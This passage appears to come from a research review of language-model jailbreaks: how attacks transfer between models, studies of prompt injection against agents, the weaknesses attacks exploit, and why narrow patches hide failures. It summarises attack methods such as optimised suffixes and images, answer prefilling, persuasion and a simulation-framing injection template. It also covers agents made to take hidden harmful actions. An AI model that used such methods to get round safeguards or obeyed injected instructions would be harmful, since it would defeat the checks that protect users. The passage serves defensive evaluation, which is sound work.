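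They expected transfer to be better between models that represent text in similar ways. Comparing the models' activations directly is difficult, since the lists of numbers differ in length and nothing makes the tenth number in one model correspond to the tenth in another. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model places close together:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers.
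2. Within each model, find the 100 prompts whose activations are nearest to those of each prompt.
3. List every link from a prompt to one of its neighbours. Call the two lists *G*_A and *G*_B.

The similarity of the models is the number of links they share, divided by the number that appear in either list:

similarity = |*G*_A ∩ *G*_B| / |*G*_A ∪ *G*_B|.

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. If the neighbours were random, it would be about 0.005. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. Because all the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

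No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity looks more like a sufficient condition for strong transfer than a necessary one. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

There are three reasons for caution. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which makes the measure look more predictive than it is. Similar models are also often related and trained on much the same data, so similarity may partly be a proxy for common origin. Finally, the AUROC is calculated without comparing each prompt to the bare request. If both models readily answer some of the 313 requests, prompts built on those requests will score well on both, and the AUROC will rise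 even if no jailbreak has transferred.

### Training on harmless answers

A correlation across existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues used distillation to make some models more alike. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses. The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but none of its responses to harmful requests. It also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve the student's ability to refuse.

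In all three experiments, the teacher and student came from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Prompts that were strong on the trained student worked better on the teacher than prompts that were strong on the original student, at every threshold the researchers used for "strong". New suffixes optimised on the trained student also transferred better than suffixes optimised on the original.

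The teacher did not change, so its vulnerability to each of the 10,329 prompts in the fixed set stayed the same. Only the selection of prompts that counted as strong on the student changed. Distillation therefore made the student a better guide to what works on the teacher. The two models may have come to share weaknesses. Alternatively, the training may have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only the most powerful prompts still passed the threshold, and those would tend to work on any model. The new suffixes are better evidence of shared weaknesses because the search ran on the changed student, although the same thresholds applied to them. The experiments cover only three pairs of models, with one training run each.

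### Is there a deeper flaw?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of "a more fundamental flaw in contextual representations computed by models", not merely because safety training fails to generalise. They argue that the vulnerability must lie in something more general than refusal training, since harmless prompts were enough to predict transfer and harmless answers were enough to increase it.

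The evidence doesn't show that the models' shared representations are flawed. Safety training covers a limited set of examples, and a model presumably extends its refusals to inputs that it represents as close to those examples. Two models that represent inputs in the same way, and that learned from similar examples, will then have gaps in their refusals in the same places. Making their representations more alike would make the gaps more alike too. On this account, shared representations explain where safety training fails to generalise.

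Separating the two explanations would require keeping the representations roughly fixed and improving only the safety training. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier come fairly close, since a few hundred added examples stopped past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and weakened suffixes on Llama 2. If such small additions to training remove most of the failures, the flaw can't be very deep. But fine-tuning also changes representations somewhat, and the suffixes that still worked may be the ones Angell and colleagues have in mind.

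They recommend safeguard classifiers outside the model, which developers can test and update separately and which would help whichever explanation is right.

### Attacks that stayed on one model

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested adversarial suffixes across 13 open models and found that transfer was limited and inconsistent. "Universal" in the title means transferable between models, so the result does not rule out one suffix working on many requests to the model it came from.

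The clearest example of such an attack uses images against vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open models of this kind. They adjusted an image step by step until the model gave harmful answers to a set of requests, then tested the image on requests not used in the search.

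When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against one model, it always worked on that model, usually after fewer than 500 steps, and for many different requests. It did almost nothing on other models, even those with the same vision component or language model. They then optimised single images against eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight, after about as many steps as for one model, but failed on every model outside the group.

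Image attacks transferred partially between near-copies of a model. When two models had started from identical weights and one had simply trained on extra data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect weakened with further training. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes to only about 40%, from 30% with no attack. An image made for eight close relatives of a target worked nearly as well on the target as one made for the target itself, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

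Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom. There are around 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but around 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used. A search over that many images could succeed against eight models by exploiting a separate quirk in each, without finding a weakness the models share.

### Inputs and internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations can transfer only if the two models' representations line up geometrically.

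Their proof uses the pair of networks mentioned earlier, which give the same output for every input but represent inputs differently. The first computes

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the input *x*, and *w* is the set of weights that turns this list into an output. The second represents the same input as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*. The matrix *Q* cancels out, so the outputs match. An attack that changes *x* must therefore have exactly the same effect on both networks.

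Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation instead. The first network's output changes by *w* · δ, and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ). If *Q* is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its size for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. Its average size, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

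√(2 / (π*H*)),

where *H* is the number of internal dimensions. For *H* = 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B, that is about 1.2%.

Angell and colleagues' similarity measure compares prompts' nearest neighbours, which stay the same when all of a model's activations are rotated. The two networks in the proof would therefore have a similarity of 1. They share every attack on the input but almost none on the internals, so the measure is sensible for text jailbreaks but would be a poor guide to internal attacks.

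To test the idea on real models, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred well between these classifiers, but attacks on the internal layers mostly did not. They also attacked language models with optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. These prompts worked on the attacked model but hardly ever on independently developed ones. The prompts did transfer consistently among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

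Gupta and colleagues argue that images given to a vision-language model, though they are inputs, act more like internal changes, which would make them only an apparent exception. A component called the projector converts visual features into the language model's internal numbers, and no two of the models they compared did this in a similar way. When they optimised an attack on the projector's output, leaving only the language model to process it, the attack did transfer.

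That experiment is good evidence that the projector blocks transfer. But classing an image as an internal attack is somewhat questionable, because every model receives the same pixels. Transfer may depend on whether two models process a given type of input in the same way, and text is the type they process most alike. Transfer isn't guaranteed even with text, as the wide spread in Gupta and colleagues' own suffix results showed.

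### Attacks from resistant models

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B, which is hard to jailbreak with suffixes, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. This may be because an attack strong enough to break a resistant model exploits something general, or because Qwen is easy to attack. Of the four models they studied, Qwen was also the most vulnerable to its own suffixes. One pair of models isn't enough to separate these explanations. Much the same properties predicted success for Llama's suffixes on Qwen as for Qwen's own suffixes, including how far a suffix moved activations away from the refusal direction. Too few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama to identify any predictors by regression.

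Separating the two effects requires attacks from several sources on the same target, which a public competition in late 2025 provided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models acting as agents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

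The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

| Model that the attacks had originally beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

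Against nearly every target, attacks worked better if they had already beaten a more resistant model. The target's own weakness can't explain this, because the target is the same in each comparison. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that beat resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

The competition is much weaker on step 1, because entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Someone who beat Opus may have first beaten several easier models with the same text, in which case the text's success on those models is no surprise. The scenarios could matter too, since Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 main ones, and every model may have done badly in those. Opus's 44 attacks are also a small sample, so each of its transfer rates is uncertain by at least 12 to 15 percentage points either way.

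Each rerun was a single attempt, and many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, these reruns succeeded at least half the time. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is high by that standard, since the attacks worked on other models about as often as one might expect them to work again on Opus.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the added models, gives a cleaner test because it was not in the competition, so entrants could not have tuned their attacks to it there. Even so, 16% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro result is good support for step 1, but step 2 also requires knowing how often that model follows a plainly worded injection.

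Dziemian and colleagues also looked for near-identical texts among the successful attacks. The largest group contained 63 texts, all submitted by one person, who told the agent in each that it was inside a simulation with its own controls. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The template clearly exploits a weakness the models share, but its author had access to all nine while developing it, so it is better evidence of breadth than of transfer in the strict sense.

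These results are for the models alone, because the organisers asked companies to switch off their safeguard classifiers. They are also getting old, since the competition has run several more times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What transfer says about each model

When steps 1 and 2 hold, transfer is good evidence that the models share a weakness, and a reason to tell the other developers about it. The cause could be shared training data, a common ancestor, or a similar way of representing text, and transfer alone doesn't identify which. Transfer is stronger evidence the more the models differ. An attack that works on two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model may only have found the same weakness twice, whereas success across separately developed families is harder to attribute to a quirk of one set of weights.

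The number of models a string works on is also little evidence of the range of requests it works for. A string could get ten models to answer one request and no others, in which case all ten may have the same narrow weakness. To find out how broad the weakness is in model B, a tester has to vary the request on model B.

Failure to transfer is even weaker evidence about how broad a weakness is. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, and those attacks may still come from a weakness that affects Qwen in many situations. Schaeffer and colleagues' images are a clearer example. Each image failed against almost every other model, yet it made the model it was designed for give harmful answers to a wide range of requests. A developer who dismissed such an image because it failed on competitors' models would miss a systemic weakness in their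 own.

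## Different attack methods and shared causes

A tester can also keep the model fixed and change the attack method. If role play gets a model to help with phishing, the tester can try encodings, suffixes and plain persuasion on the same requests. If they all work, the weakness probably has more to do with phishing than with role play.

Many role-play successes can't show that a model has a general problem with phishing. Suppose it has no such problem, but each attack family has a 20% chance of working on phishing requests because of a quirk specific to that family. If role play has such a quirk, 200 role-play prompts may all succeed, so the chance of seeing 200 successes is still about 20%. The chance that role play, encodings and suffixes all work this way is 0.8% if their quirks are independent.

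### Results by attack family

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco ran up to four attack families on each of three Anthropic models. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and builds on the rest. In PAIR, the attacker model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) recast a request once, for example by appealing to authority, and get no feedback. The fourth family, h4rm3l, applies fixed changes such as ciphers and stock role-play templates. These are the success rates after the five judges had reread the flagged responses:

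| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rows count attempts differently. A TAP attempt is a whole search of up to three rounds, while an h4rm3l attempt is a single prompt, and each request got six of these prompts. But even if h4rm3l's 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, it would have succeeded on only 1% of requests, so fixed disguises are much weaker even after accounting for the different units.

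Fable 5.1 stands out because persuasion alone worked almost as well as search. A newer attacker model wrote the prompts used against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise in persuasion's success rate from 0.42% on Fable 5. But a better attacker should have helped TAP by a similar factor, and TAP's rate less than doubled.

Opus 4.8's cybersecurity results show agreement between attack methods. PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests, TAP on 11.4% and PAP on 7.0%. h4rm3l also did best on cybersecurity, at 0.5%. None of the four got above 0.6% against Fable 5. The same judges scored both models, so the higher rates on Opus 4.8 are unlikely to come from judges being too ready to call security advice harmful. Opus 4.8 probably has a weakness in how it handles such requests.

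The four results are not independent, however, because one attacker model wrote the prompts for TAP, PAIR and PAP against Opus 4.8. If that model is good at inventing security pretexts, all three methods will do well on security. h4rm3l makes fixed changes that don't depend on an attacker model, so its successes are more informative than one would expect from so few. A tester who suspects a shared step can try that step alone. Here, that means sending the pretext without any search and seeing how much of the success remains.

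### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes that different attack methods might share. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, summarise them as competing objectives, where helpfulness conflicts with safety, and mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to cover every domain.

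A model that has learned to keep a surprise party secret might reveal it because of competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. The objectives compete when a user tells the model to start its answer with "The party begins at", because it has also learned to follow instructions about format and can't easily follow this one and keep the secret. Another user might get the time by asking in Morse code, which is a case of mismatched generalisation because the model can read Morse but learned secrecy only in ordinary English.

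Either cause can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact, but used this way, the two causes don't predict anything. For example, when a model answers harmful questions phrased in the past tense, one can say that refusal training didn't cover the past tense, or that refusing conflicted with answering questions about history.

Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives both yield predictions if their conditions are stated in advance. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, an unusual format should work only on models that can read it, and should stop working once safety training covers it. If competing objectives are the cause, a stronger competing instruction should make the attack more effective, even in plain English.

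Recent results fit the prediction about formats fairly well. The fixed disguises in h4rm3l hardly work any more. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found that swapping letters for look-alike symbols, or splitting a request into pieces, did slightly worse than asking plainly on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety training has probably caught up with these formats. The two causes are useful for thinking of attacks to try, but poor for forecasting which will work. Neither indicates which gap will close next, and neither would have led anyone to expect persuasion to work so much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

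### Sorting attacks by the weakness they exploit

More detailed schemes try to do better. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort 43 jailbreak methods by four weaknesses:

- **Out-of-distribution:** the attack uses a language or format that was rare in training.
- **Implicit pattern:** it imitates human behaviour that the model has learned to go along with, such as role play.
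- **Attention dilution:** it surrounds the harmful part with other text.
- **Prefix dependency:** it exploits the way a model continues from earlier text without going back to evaluate it.

The categories overlap a lot. Of the 43 methods, 31 are in more than one category, and 34 count as implicit-pattern attacks. The 34 include GCG, although its strings are mostly gibberish and don't obviously imitate any human behaviour. The implicit-pattern label is so broad that two methods sharing it may have very little in common.

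Zhou and colleagues also pair each weakness with defences, such as training in more languages for out-of-distribution attacks and splitting up the input for attention dilution. If the scheme is right, each defence should stop the attacks in its own category and do much less against the others. The survey derives the pairings from its definitions, though, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

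Dhahbi and Thimmaraju instead sort attacks by the check each must get past. A check can apply to the input or the output, and it can look for literal wording or intent, which makes four "checkpoints". An engineer could respond to the same attack differently depending on the scheme. Zhou and colleagues would class an enciphered request as an out-of-distribution attack and broaden the training. In the checkpoint scheme, it is an attack on the literal input check, so the engineer would start by looking at the filter.

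### The search for one internal cause

In 2024, Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery searched a model's activations for directions that correspond to types of jailbreak. If different types shared a direction, one intervention might stop them all. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, cite that work among studies suggesting that jailbreak features are universal, but describe the control it achieved over model behaviour as limited.

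Kirch and colleagues tested the idea with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a model's activations at the last token of a prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

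Kirch and colleagues then left each of the most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy on the omitted method was 74% to 79% for Ministral 8B, depending on the type of probe, but only 41% to 64% for the other models. A probe that had learned a feature common to all jailbreaks should have worked on the omitted method too. They conclude that different methods exploit different features.

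The probes may have failed on new methods even if all the methods share a cause, because success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe can therefore score well by identifying which method produced the prompt, without detecting anything about why jailbreaks succeed, and this doesn't work on a new method. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

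They also used the probes to steer the models, changing activations in a middle layer until the probe predicted success or failure. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, steering toward success raised average compliance from 21% to 41%, and steering toward failure lowered it to 5%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 12%. The steering results came from a probe that can learn curved boundaries. Steering with a purely linear probe moved compliance only to 28% or 15%, so a single straight direction probably misses part of what affects compliance.

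The steering shows that the probes found something that affects compliance. But the test requests were plain, so the results don't show that the same steering would stop any of the 35 attacks. The best evidence for a shared mechanism is still the work on suffixes and the refusal direction, most of which concerns a single attack family.

### Model, safeguard classifier or agent software

The cause may also lie outside the model. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one of their four checkpoints, and ran 3,312 tests. They scored each response from 0% for a full refusal to 100% for full compliance, with two steps in between for partial leaks. The average scores were:

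| Check that the technique targets | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Literal wording of the input | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the input | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Literal wording of the output | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the output | 82% | 80% | 78% |

The output checks look weakest, but the techniques aimed at them also give the request a legitimate-sounding purpose, as the techniques aimed at input intent do. That shared step may account for nearly all of the attacks' success with Gemini, whose full-compliance rate is 33% or 34% in each of the last three rows. Claude's full-compliance rate rises from 3% to 24% and then 39%, so the additional steps seem to matter for that model.

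The judge saw the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether a response fulfilled it. Some of the leaks may be ordinary advice on detecting crime. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also call their pipeline an abstraction, since safety training affects every stage. An outsider can't tell from the response alone which layer failed, but a developer can find out by logging each layer's decision or rerunning the prompt with the classifiers switched off.

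Missing responses raise a similar problem. In Franco's TAP and PAP runs, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91% of the time and Fable 5 only 56%. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. So most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from returning nothing, which either the model or something around it could have caused. This comparison may favor either model, because they answered different prompts. Under PAP, Fable 5 did much better even among answered attempts, with attacks succeeding 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

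Agents add more places where something can go wrong. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, memory and the results of earlier steps. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the open model GPT-OSS-20B on its own with the same model inside a six-agent system for analysing a shop's sales. The researchers began with 38 harmful objectives that the bare model refused when asked directly. An attacker model, refining its prompts for up to four rounds, got the bare model to comply with 15 of them. The researchers then tried 15 of the remaining 23 objectives at 29 steps of the agent system's work, for up to five rounds each. On average, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time at steps involving tool calls and 37% of the time at other steps.

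Wicaksono and colleagues call these "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, but luck could explain a good part of the result. If all 38 objectives were equally hard and every round had the same chance of success, a second five-round search on the bare model would succeed on about 47% of the objectives where the first had failed. The real figure would be lower because objectives differ in difficulty, but without running that second search, we can't know how much the agent added.

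The researchers also report exploits that work only on the bare model. The 15 prompts that had broken the bare model succeeded 57% of the time on average when inserted into the agent's work as user messages, and 40% as tool results. But the researchers had selected those prompts because they had worked once. Prompts refined inside the agent lost 50% to 80% of their effect when sent again in the same context, so the bare-model prompts might well have weakened even if resent to the bare model.

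The differences between steps are more convincing. Success rates ranged from 13% to 87% across the 29 steps, a wider range than chance would normally produce with 15 prompts per step. The surrounding context seems to matter, though few of these failures clearly belong to the agent alone or the model alone.

### How many weaknesses are there in 448 jailbreaks?

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, with 63 from random search and 385 from combinations chosen by an expert. They report 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 from random search and 231 from the expert's combinations. They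 found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every jailbreak was a combination of techniques from a list of 67. Some techniques present the request, for example as a gap to fill in a made-up technical document. Others add a persona, encode the text or send a follow-up. The random search covered 1,000 combinations, and an experienced red teamer specified another 500.

The totals therefore depend on how many combinations the researchers tried. A random search of 2,000 combinations would probably have found about 126 jailbreaks for Grok instead of 63. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and if 6.3% of those worked, Grok would have over six million universal jailbreaks, which obviously wouldn't each reflect a separate weakness.

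Timm and colleagues do correct for near-duplicates when they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. They measure the overlap ρ between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that appear in either, after removing any technique common to every candidate. If one jailbreak uses a persona, a fake document and a cipher, and another uses the same persona and document with a follow-up, then ρ is 2/4, or 0.5. For *n* equally reliable jailbreaks with the same overlap between every pair, their formula for the effective number reduces to

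*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, ten jailbreaks count as 1.8 and 385 count as 2.0. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many more the search finds. The headline totals don't include this correction, and the correction itself is based on shared techniques. These are only a rough guide to shared weaknesses, because two jailbreaks with no technique in common may still exploit the same fault.

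Other signs suggest that the number of weaknesses is small. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the random and expert searches had similar patterns of success, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively. This is plausible, but both searches drew on the same list of techniques, and similar averages don't prove a common fault. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The true number is probably far closer to a few dozen than to 448, and it could be a handful.

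Counting techniques would not answer the question either. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. Defenses had improved for biology, perhaps because of a classifier for that subject, but the techniques still worked in other domains.

To count weaknesses, an evaluator has to decide which findings belong together. Grouping them by attack method is easiest because it requires only the prompts. But if role play and appeals to authority both work because the model accepts any stated purpose, this grouping counts one weakness twice. It also merges separate weaknesses when role play works because of more than one fault. Grouping by internal similarity requires the model's weights and a measure of similarity, and the probe experiments show that such a measure can easily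 pick up the attack method instead of the cause. Grouping by common repair treats findings that disappear under the same fix as one weakness. This is the most useful approach for an engineer, but it is also the slowest, and a very broad fix will put nearly everything in one group.

Some failures are easy to group. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time. Harmful answers rose from 0.3% of requests to as much as 99.4%. The many failed prompts share one method and probably need only one repair, since a company hosting the model could stop users from writing the start of its answers.

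Two independent searches can be used to make a rough estimate of how many groups nobody has found yet. If one team finds 12 groups and another finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If the teams used the same techniques, their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams, and the estimate will be too low. FAR.AI's two searches drew on the same list of 67 techniques, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. TAP, which does adapt, succeeded on 5% of requests to Fable 5 in Franco's tests, while FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model.

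## What patching a prompt fixes and what it hides

Grouping failures by common repair works only if engineers can tell when a repair has succeeded. The usual check is to run the reported prompt again, and almost any patch will pass it. (A patch here means any change to the model or its safeguards in response to a reported failure.)

### From blocking a string to changing the model

Fixes range from very narrow to very broad:

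| Fix | What the engineer changes | Usual cost in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported string | A filter in front of the model | Almost none |
| Train on the reported prompt | The weights of the model or of a classifier | Usually small, but hard to predict |
| Train on generated variants | The same weights, with many more examples | Small or large, depending partly on the harmless examples in the mix |
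| Add a classifier for a class of content | A separate model that checks prompts, answers or both | Falls mainly on harmless questions about the same subject |
| Adversarial training | The model's weights, while an attacker keeps searching for new failures | Potentially large, with few published figures |
| Change internal representations | The internal activity that leads to a refusal or a harmful answer | Potentially large, and different for each method |

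Blocking a string doesn't change the model, and one extra space may be enough to get past the block. Training on the reported prompt may also change how the model responds to similar prompts, but the engineer has little control over which ones. Training on generated variants gives the model more examples to generalise from. The past-tense fix used this method, but it also made the model refuse more borderline requests.

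The last row of the table includes both the reduced attention to suffixes described earlier and circuit breakers, a training method that diverts internal activity away from harmful answers. Xu and colleagues found that circuit breakers slightly lowered a model's accuracy on harmless maths and logic questions. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) wrote in *STACK* that they knew of no major developer that had adopted adversarial training or circuit breakers, and suggested over-refusal as one possible reason. OpenAI has since described using adversarial training on a very large scale.

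### How a patch can hide a weakness

The argument that patches hide weaknesses has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reported prompts are a small part of a larger failure region.
2. The patch stops those prompts and little else in the region.
3. The developer judges the patch by rerunning the reported prompts.
4. Therefore the measured failure rate falls much further than the real one, and the developer wrongly concludes that the weakness is gone.

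Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of 2,500 wordings of a request, and each wording either always fails or never does. Users report 20 of the failures, and the developer blocks those 20. When the developer reruns the reported prompts, the failure rate drops from 100% to 0%. Across all 2,500 wordings, 980 still fail, so the overall rate has dropped only from 40% to 39.2%. An attacker who picks wordings at random needed 2.5 tries on average to find a failure before the patch, and now needs 2.55.

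Xu and colleagues measure a defence by the relative fall in the attack success rate,

ν = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. In this example ν is 100% on the reported prompts and 2% over all the wordings. At 20 prompts per round, the developer would need 49 rounds of patching to bring the overall rate down to 1%.

If the failure is isolated, the first premise is false and the patch has fixed the problem. The second depends on the kind of patch, and experiments can test it. The third is the easiest to remove, since the weakness stays hidden only because nobody tests fresh wordings. If the developer tried ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten would pass would be below 1%.

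The starting figure of 100% is misleading too, because it counts the runs that led to the reports. Suppose each reported prompt fails 30% of the time. If the patch did nothing, rerunning the 20 prompts once would show about six failures, which would look like a 70% drop in failures. The developer therefore has to measure the failure rate just before the patch as well as after it.

A narrow patch can leave the developer knowing less about the weakness than before, because the reported prompts were the only known examples of it and they no longer trigger it.

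### Three measures of a fix

Research on model editing offers a better way to score a patch. Model editing changes a fact stored in a trained model without training the model again, for example when a country gets a new prime minister. Researchers commonly check three things:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new name when asked the edited question.
- **Generalisation:** it also gives the new name when the question is worded differently.
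- **Locality:** its answers about other countries stay the same.

Reliability measures whether a patch works on the reported prompts, generalisation whether it works on related prompts that played no part in the fix, and locality whether the system still answers harmless requests. The developer who blocked 20 wordings fixed all 20 reported failures and none of the other 980, and the system still answered harmless requests. Refusing every request on the subject would have fixed all 1,000 failures, but the system would also have refused harmless questions about it. All three results are needed to tell a good patch from these two.

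Tests of locality, meaning whether a patch leaves other behavior unchanged, can easily miss problems if they use unrelated prompts. Ordinary conversation will hardly ever trigger a patch made in response to a poem about passwords. Harmless poems and harmless questions about passwords are much more likely to show a problem.

### A patched Go program

The board game Go is a good test of whether a repair generalises, because every game has a winner, so no one has to judge what counts as harmful. Players place stones and capture those they surround. The best programs play far better than people, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source one. The attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured it. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat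 it. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded with a patch that, from December 2022, started a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the patched program never lost to the original attacker. But after they trained that attacker further against the patched program, it won 92% of its games. Its new strategy was a slight variant of the old one, and finding it took 8% as much computing as the defence. The developer later added positions from two newer attackers to the training games, but another variant still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.

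Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, each time training the program against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved program. Given a moderate amount of search, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was trained on. But the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 search steps per move.

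They also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the earlier versions. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 steps per move, using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into that program. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had given some protection.

Most of the attacks that worked reliably used a ring in some form. To a person, they all appear to exploit the same mistake, and a beginner can learn to avoid them all at once. Training seems to have taught KataGo to handle the shapes it encountered without correcting the general error. The network's design is not the cause, because Tseng and colleagues built a strong program with a quite different design, and it lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

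One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games at 512 steps. It exploited a separate weakness, not one the patch had hidden, so a successful new attack is not by itself proof that a patch failed.

Over the study's nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

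### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences for language models stop the attacks they were first tested on but fail against attacks adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the success rates rose above 90%. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from attackers.

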